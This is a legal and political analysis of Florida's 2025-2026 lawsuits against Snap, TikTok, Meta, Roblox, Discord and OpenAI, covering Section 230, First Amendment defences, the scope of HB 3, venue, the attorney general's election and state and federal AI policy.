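Recasting a claim as one about product design does not always work. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a 15-year-old boy alleged that the dating app had matched him with adult men who raped him. He too pleaded defective design, but the Ninth Circuit found that his claims depended on a duty to control communication between users. It also rejected a claim based on Grindr's statement that it aimed to create a "safe and secure environment", treating this as a general description of how the company moderated its service.

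A year earlier, the same court had allowed a deception claim against Yolo, an anonymous messaging app. Yolo had promised to reveal and ban users who sent harassing messages, and allegedly did neither. Florida would therefore do better to rely on specific promises by Discord, such as a promise to scan private messages, than on general assurances of safety.

#### Text that ChatGPT writes

The Section 230 defence looks weakest for ChatGPT. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the material, and OpenAI's model composes each reply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text. His remark closely follows the law's wording, though it was not a ruling.

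OpenAI could argue that users write the prompts and that other people wrote much of the model's training text. But a user who asks about a handgun does not supply the answer, and training on other people's sentences is different from passing them on unchanged. This argument would be stronger when ChatGPT searches the web and quotes a page accurately.

In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office says OpenAI shapes its model's replies through human trainers who helped teach the model, a memory feature that draws on earlier conversations, and published "Model Specifications" that set its policies. These details make it harder for OpenAI to say that somebody else supplied the content. They could also help OpenAI argue that the replies reflect its own editorial choices, which the First Amendment might protect.

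### The First Amendment beyond HB 3

The two defences can conflict. For Section 230, TikTok has to argue that the videos in its feed are other people's speech, while its First Amendment defence treats choosing and arranging them as its own expression. TikTok can plead both, and if a court follows *Anderson* and rejects the Section 230 defence because recommending videos is TikTok's own expression, that reasoning helps its First Amendment defence.

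Florida has some room to argue that TikTok's feed is not expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court protected feeds that apply a platform's own content standards, but it did not decide whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. If TikTok recommends dance videos only because a girl watched the last three to the end, it is hard to identify a message the company is conveying. But TikTok also has rules about content, so its feed probably reflects both those rules and users' behaviour.

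In the Discord case, the terms of any court order matter more than the legal theory behind it. Age checks and limits on messages from strangers apply regardless of what users say, so a court would probably treat them as content-neutral. They would still burden teenagers who use Discord to talk to people they have not met, such as other members of a chess server. A requirement to scan every message would be more intrusive, especially for adults.

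#### Is chatbot output protected speech?

Two trial courts considered chatbot output in the same week of May 2025, and neither fully resolved how the law should treat it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, said she was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify.

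Conway let the company raise its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed product liability claims over defects in the app rather than the ideas in its conversations. OpenAI has argued in the private suits over the Florida State shooting that ChatGPT is not a product, and Conway's ruling helps Florida answer that argument. But it does not bind the judge in Highlands County, and no appeals court reviewed it before the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

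The other case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, was a defamation suit in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. The decision shows that such warnings can matter, and Florida complains that OpenAI's advertisements omit them. It did not establish a general right to free speech for chatbot output.

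OpenAI has a plausible case that the First Amendment protects at least some of ChatGPT's replies. People chose the model's training and rules, and users come to it for information and ideas. A teenager reading ChatGPT's explanation of the Civil War is receiving information even if no person at OpenAI wrote the sentences. Florida's proposed ban on minors using ChatGPT would therefore burden users' rights even if ChatGPT had none.

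Protection would not make every answer lawful. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Florida has no comparable concession from OpenAI.

### What the HB 3 ruling lends to the other suits

The October ruling helps Florida most directly against Snap and TikTok, because the state is enforcing against them the law that the Eleventh Circuit found likely constitutional. It also helps somewhat against Meta, because Florida can cite it to argue that limiting minors' compulsive use is an important interest and that a rule about design features need not target any message.

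But HB 3 does not require any platform to remove features such as auto-play and endless scrolling. A platform can keep them for adults while refusing accounts to young children, so the court had no reason to decide whether Florida could make Meta switch those features off.

Who writes the rule also matters. Legislators set HB 3's age limits and two-hour usage test, and the judges relied on the law's narrow reach. FDUTPA forbids unfair practices in general terms and contains no age limit for Instagram or ChatGPT. If Florida wins the orders it wants, a trial judge will have to write those rules. Even a content-neutral injunction faces the stricter *Madsen* test if it restricts speech.

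The ruling offers least support for the claims about what ChatGPT tells people. HB 3 applies whether a child is watching football highlights or a video about self-harm. In its complaint against OpenAI, Florida alleges in part that particular answers encouraged violence, suicide or eating disorders. If those answers are protected speech, a rule against them would depend on their content, and Florida could not rely only on the reasoning in HB 3's favour.

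The Discord case falls somewhere in between. Florida hardly needs the October ruling to prove its strong interest in preventing sexual exploitation. The difficulty is showing that FDUTPA, negligence or nuisance law supports the changes it wants.

### Would HB 3 cover ChatGPT?

To bring an HB 3 claim against OpenAI, Florida would have to show that ChatGPT meets all four of the law's conditions.

ChatGPT probably meets the literal wording of the condition that users can either upload content or view other users' content, because people routinely upload photos and documents to it. OpenAI could reply that the legislature meant uploading for other people to see, since the law defines a "social media platform" and a pupil who uploads a worksheet is not posting it to anyone. A court that accepted this argument would still have to consider ChatGPT's features for sharing conversations.

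ChatGPT seems most likely to fail the condition on time spent by under-16s, which requires at least 10% of its daily users under 16 to average two hours or more a day. The average counts only the days on which they use the service, according to the statutory text quoted in the Florida Attorney General's complaint against Snap. A boy who talks to ChatGPT for three hours every Saturday, and on no other day, would therefore exceed the two-hour threshold.

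Florida alleges that some children become dependent on ChatGPT, but the public complaint does not give the share who use it for long periods. OpenAI's records could provide that figure. Many children probably use ChatGPT only briefly, for a few homework questions or a recipe.

**Algorithms that select content.** ChatGPT's memory feature analyses information about a user, and the model tailors its replies accordingly. It is less clear whether ChatGPT "selects" content, because it usually writes a new answer, whereas TikTok picks an existing video. Florida could point to ChatGPT's web searches, which choose among existing pages, but a judge could reasonably decide that lawmakers had feeds in mind.

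A phone alert that ChatGPT has finished a task may well count as an addictive feature under HB 3, and one listed feature is enough. The law covers push notifications about "specific activities or events related to the user's account", in the wording quoted by Branch (2025) in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*. A chat window has no obvious equivalent of auto-play video, and private replies do not carry public counts of likes. ChatGPT's ordinary chat also does not fit the definition of live-streaming in the Florida Senate's summary of the law, which refers to broadcasting live video.

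OpenAI might also invoke the exemption for services used only for email or direct messages. That seems a poor fit for ChatGPT, which searches the web and produces documents and images. The exemption also refers to messages visible only to the sender and recipients, which suggests communication between people.

HB 3 can already affect a chatbot that is part of a covered platform. Snapchat users message My AI much as they message a friend. If Snap closes a 13-year-old's account, the child also loses access to My AI, even though the chatbot might not meet HB 3's conditions as a separate service.

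A chatbot company could therefore fall under HB 3 if it added a social feed that teenagers watched for hours, while a chatbot with no feed could remain outside the law even if some children became deeply attached to it. To regulate that attachment directly, legislators would need a law written for chatbots.

### Five counties and four appeals courts

Florida's suits against Snap, Roblox, OpenAI, TikTok and Meta are before courts in Santa Rosa, Baker, Highlands, St. Lucie and Pasco counties, respectively. In the Snap, OpenAI and TikTok complaints, the state justifies its choice of county on the ground that the claims arose there. Because the companies have users throughout Florida, this ground gives the state a wide choice of courts.

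The state relies partly on local examples to show that a company based elsewhere has a sufficient connection to Florida. The Snap complaint describes a user in Pensacola who sees an advertisement for a florist there, and the TikTok complaint uses a customer on South Hutchinson Island. The state can also rely on a provision of HB 3, cited in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief, Civil Penalties, and Other Statutory Relief* (2026), that subjects a platform to the jurisdiction of Florida's courts if it lets an under-16 create an account. Florida has no such provision to use against OpenAI, although constitutional limits on jurisdiction apply in both cases.

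The Arkansas Attorney General's Office sued Roblox and Discord in Los Angeles, so a California judge and jury may decide what happened to children in Arkansas. Florida is keeping its claims before Florida judges and jurors.

It also keeps the cases out of the large federal proceeding in Oakland, where Moody's 2023 suit against Meta ended up. But Florida spent almost 17 months getting the Snap case back to state court.

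Separate suits give the state several chances to win. Florida courts generally hold a party to an earlier finding only in a later dispute with the same opponent. If a judge decided that Roblox's design was not unfair, Discord could cite the reasoning but could not use the finding to stop Florida from raising a similar claim. Under the same rule, if Florida won against one company, it would have to prove its case again against the next.

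Appeals could add to the differences. Those in the Snap and Roblox cases would go to the First District Court of Appeal, Meta's to the Second, TikTok's to the Fourth and OpenAI's to the Sixth. If only one of these courts has ruled on a legal question, trial judges throughout Florida must follow its ruling. Once two disagree, trial judges follow the appeals court for their own district, so an app's design might count as a public nuisance in the Fourth District but not in the Sixth. The Florida Supreme Court can settle such conflicts.

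Courts could also impose different requirements on different companies, and each company could still obey its own order. A judge in Pasco County might require Meta to check identity documents, while one in St. Lucie County might let TikTok estimate ages from face scans. FDUTPA injunctions normally apply throughout Florida, so a 15-year-old in Miami would face different checks on Instagram and TikTok, and might move to the app that was easier to fool.

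## Elections, the legislature and federal policy

Uthmeier filed to run for a full term on 25 February 2025, eight days after he took office, so he was already a candidate when he first sued a platform. He won a four-year term on 3 November 2026 (Brutus and Staletovich, 2026, *In Palm Beach County, Republican James Uthmeier celebrates victory*). He took 50.9% of the vote and beat José Javier Rodríguez, a Democratic former state senator, by about 151,000 votes.

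### The governor's ally on the ballot

Uthmeier joined DeSantis's office as a lawyer in 2019 and became chief of staff in 2021. In August 2023 he took over the governor's unsuccessful presidential campaign. He was chief of staff when DeSantis signed HB 3 in 2024, and he now enforces that law.

DeSantis and Uthmeier both made technology companies a political target in 2026. DeSantis accused fellow Republicans of serving a "Big Tech cartel" when they refused to pass his AI bill. Eight weeks before the election, Uthmeier said he would push for new penalties on chatbot companies (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*).

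Technology was only part of Uthmeier's public profile. In *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal*, Payne (2026) called him "an aggressive culture warrior" who had clashed with organisations from the NFL to Planned Parenthood. Rodríguez promised to investigate Uthmeier's role in the Hope Florida affair, in which a Medicaid contractor paid $10 million to a charity linked to the governor's wife. In August a leaked grand jury report on the payment led to calls for Uthmeier to resign, according to CBS News' *Democratic candidates call for resignations of Uthmeier and Moody*. He denied wrongdoing. On 7 October an appeals court ordered the whole report expunged, ruling that the grand jury had exceeded its authority and rejecting its conclusion that the money had been misappropriated.

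### What the dates can show about motive

| Date | Step | Time before the election |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2025 | Sues Snap | 18 months |
| 11 December 2025 | Sues Roblox | Almost 11 months |
| 1 June 2026 | Sues OpenAI | 5 months |
| 15 June 2026 | Sues TikTok | 4½ months |
| 26 August 2026 | Rejects Meta's national settlement | 10 weeks |
| 8 September 2026 | Proposes new penalties for AI companies | 8 weeks |
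| 28 September 2026 | Asks for a temporary injunction against OpenAI | 36 days |
| 7 October 2026 | Asks for limits on Meta | 27 days |
| 15 October 2026 | Sues Discord | 19 days |

The legal campaign quickened as the vote approached. Several polls in September and October put the candidates within two points of each other, so Uthmeier had good reason to want favourable headlines.

The timing of each of the last three filings also has an ordinary explanation. The OpenAI case returned to state court only in September. Meta's settlement in late August gave Florida a new argument about what the company could afford to do. Discord's documents were due in April, and six months is a plausible time to review them and draft a complaint. Uthmeier may still have rushed or delayed one of these filings to suit the campaign. The dates alone don't show whether he did, and no emails or testimony about how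 his office chose them have been reported.

The next election for his office is in 2030. If new cases against platforms largely stop in 2027, the electoral explanation will look stronger, though the test is imperfect because he may have other ambitions. According to *MAGA footsoldier races as blue tsunami collapses GOP’s legal machine* (2026), an article on the left-leaning site Raw Story that cites Politico, lawyers and officials expect him to take over the leading role in Republican legal fights from Texas, where a Democrat won the attorney general's race.

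Motive matters much less to courts than to voters. If TikTok misled parents, the suing official's desire for their votes is no defence. The main exception is retaliation for protected speech. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for records from a media watchdog, because he had probably been punishing the group for its reporting. A platform making that argument would need evidence that Florida sued because of something the platform had said.

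### The AI bill that the House would not take up

DeSantis warned that AI without limits would bring "an age of darkness and deceit" and spent much of his last year in office promoting what he called an AI Bill of Rights. The Senate passed it as SB 482 by 35 votes to 2 on 4 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026*, but the House did not pass it. DeSantis then added AI to the agenda of a special session on congressional maps.

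On 28 April the Senate passed the bill again, by 37 to 1, as Costeines (2026) reported in *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*. The Republican Erin Grall, who cast the only vote against it, objected in part that it did not let people sue companies themselves. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, had already announced that his chamber would not consider the bill because no House member had filed a version, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026). He said AI was "bigger than just one state".

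The fight was among Republicans, whom Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) described as divided over whether states should regulate AI at all. Perez and DeSantis had also been feuding since Perez became speaker, so the House's refusal may have had as much to do with that feud as with regulating chatbots. The heated rhetoric included the question, in a video quoted by the Miami Herald (2026), of whether lawmakers would vote for "the digital Epsteins", meaning technology billionaires.

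#### Does the OpenAI suit replace the bill?

The bill dealt mainly with companion chatbots, which imitate an emotional relationship. It would have required a parent's consent before a minor could use one, and regular reminders that the chatbot was not human. A company would normally have had 45 days to correct a violation before facing a fine of up to $50,000, according to WLRN's *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026). The attorney general could have skipped the grace period for serious violations.

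Uthmeier's September motion against OpenAI asks for stricter limits than the bill would have imposed. The bill would have let a 16-year-old talk to a companion chatbot with a parent's permission, while the order he seeks would bar the same teenager from using ChatGPT even for schoolwork. He also wants a halt to new models, which is not among the bill's reported terms.

So Florida is asking a judge for rules that its legislature has not enacted, and in some respects for stricter ones. That does not make the suit improper, because the legislature passed FDUTPA and a failed bill does not narrow it. The House never voted on the AI bill, so its failure is weak evidence of what most members thought. Uthmeier had also opened his first inquiry into OpenAI before the special session began. The objection is stronger for remedies, because a judge asked to choose between parental consent and a total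 ban has no guidance from the legislature on which to prefer.

In September, Uthmeier also went back to the legislature with a proposal to impose criminal penalties on companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). A new law could remove the need for prosecutors to prove that the company intended the crime, but the US Constitution bars Florida from applying it to the 2025 university shooting.

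The proposal may have a better chance in 2027. The new House speaker, Sam Garrison, told members on 17 November to treat AI's dangers as urgent, as Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026) reported in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*. He also announced a committee on advanced technology and digital security, according to Focal News' *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026). Byron Donalds, the Republican who succeeds DeSantis in January, is harder to predict. In March a political committee that supports the AI industry gave $5 million to help him, but the state Senate has twice passed an AI bill almost unanimously.

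### Federal limits on state AI laws

Perez relied on an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, which takes an act of Congress or a rule from an agency authorized by Congress. Trump's order told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a draft federal law to override state AI rules, with an exception for state laws on child safety.

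Much of Florida's bill seems to fit that exception, but WLRN reported that the administration contacted Perez to discourage it. The two positions do not strictly conflict, since the exception concerns what Congress should leave alone and the bill also covered adults. Still, the episode suggests that a state cannot count on White House support just because its AI bill protects children.

Congress has been slower to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law. By early December there were no reports that Congress had passed a law overriding state AI rules in general.

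#### Would the lawsuits survive?

A federal law that covered only AI would probably not affect most of Florida's cases, because the suits against Snap, TikTok, Meta, Roblox and Discord are mainly about accounts, safety claims and contact with strangers. But if the law defined AI to include the algorithms that choose videos, TikTok could argue that it protected its feed.

The OpenAI suit is more exposed to federal policy, although it relies on general laws about deception, negligence and nuisance. The White House recommendations would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect consumers and children, but not regulate AI development or penalise developers for other people's crimes. An order to correct a false safety claim would fit within those limits, but a halt to new models or the criminal penalties that Uthmeier proposed would be very hard to reconcile with them.

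The effect of a federal AI law on Florida's claims would depend largely on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from adding "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred some negligence claims, because a duty that a court enforces is a requirement too. If Congress used similar language for AI without protecting general laws, OpenAI could try to have some of Florida's claims dismissed.

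These federal plans put Uthmeier in an awkward position. Trump endorsed him in October 2025. Eight months later, Uthmeier sued one of the country's leading AI companies while Trump was trying to keep states out of AI policy.

### The charge of regulation by lawsuit

Businesses have long complained that attorneys general use lawsuits to impose rules that legislators never wrote. The complaint is weak in the Snap and TikTok cases, because Uthmeier is enforcing age limits that legislators set, but it is much stronger against his request that Meta stop showing third-party advertisements to teenagers, which no Florida statute requires.

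NetChoice, the ACLU and other opponents of HB 3 have focused on speech and privacy. Those concerns become political when enforcement depends on an elected official's choices. Judge Rosenbaum, for example, worried that Florida might pass on the identity of a Trump critic. Florida answers that it is protecting consumers and that existing law forbids what the companies did. It could also argue that Uthmeier cannot impose these rules alone, since a judge has to grant each order and the companies can appeal.

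Florida's best evidence against the charge of partisanship is that Democrats bring the same cases. Democratic attorneys general sued Discord or Meta in New Jersey, Nevada and New Mexico, while Republicans brought the Texas and Arkansas suits. Most attorneys general of both parties accepted the Meta settlement. New Jersey's governor appoints the attorney general, so Matthew Platkin did not need to win an election to keep his job when he sued Discord.

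Lawsuits can be political even when attorneys general of both parties bring them. Ken Paxton of Texas, who ran for the US Senate in 2026, and Aaron Ford of Nevada, who ran for governor, both sued Discord that May. Suing technology companies over harm to children is popular with voters of every kind, which gives any ambitious attorney general a reason to do it. Florida stands out for how much it asks for. Few other states turned down Meta's money, and none is reported to have asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models.

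### The 2021 law on content moderation

Florida, which accuses platforms of doing too little to protect children, has also spent five years defending a law meant to limit what they remove. DeSantis signed SB 7072 in May 2021, a few months after the largest platforms suspended Trump. The law prohibits large platforms from banning candidates for office, with fines of up to $250,000 a day for banning a statewide candidate. Platforms must also apply their rules consistently, explain each removal to the user, and change their rules no more than once every 30 days.

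Judge Robert Hinkle, a federal judge in Tallahassee, blocked the law before it took effect. The Eleventh Circuit largely agreed with him in 2022. Judge Newsom wrote that opinion and, four years later, the ruling in favour of HB 3. The Supreme Court set the 2022 decision aside in *Moody v. NetChoice*, and Hinkle was still issuing rulings in the case in June 2026.

The two aims can be consistent. A state may believe that adults should be free to argue about elections on Facebook and that 12-year-olds should not have accounts there. HB 3 does not require platforms to delete political posts, and a false statement about safety is deceptive regardless of how the company treats politicians. Florida can also argue that both policies require platforms to keep their promises to users.

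Florida's criticism of Discord conflicts with SB 7072 over moderation. The state faults Discord for failing to enforce its safety measures, but enforcing them would in practice mean removing more people and messages. If a large platform changed its rules on the first of the month to stop a new trick that predators were using, and the predators adapted within a week, SB 7072 would make the platform wait until the next month to change its rules again. SB 7072 would also require the platform to explain each removal, which would slow moderators down and could show an offender how the platform had caught him.

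Florida's legal arguments also conflict. To defend SB 7072, the state has argued that platforms mostly carry other people's speech and are not speaking when they decide what to show. Against TikTok, it would help the state to argue that the feed is the company's own speech, to get around Section 230. Florida can try to reconcile these positions by saying that a feed is TikTok's conduct but not its speech. TikTok's lawyers will probably cite the state's earlier briefs against it.
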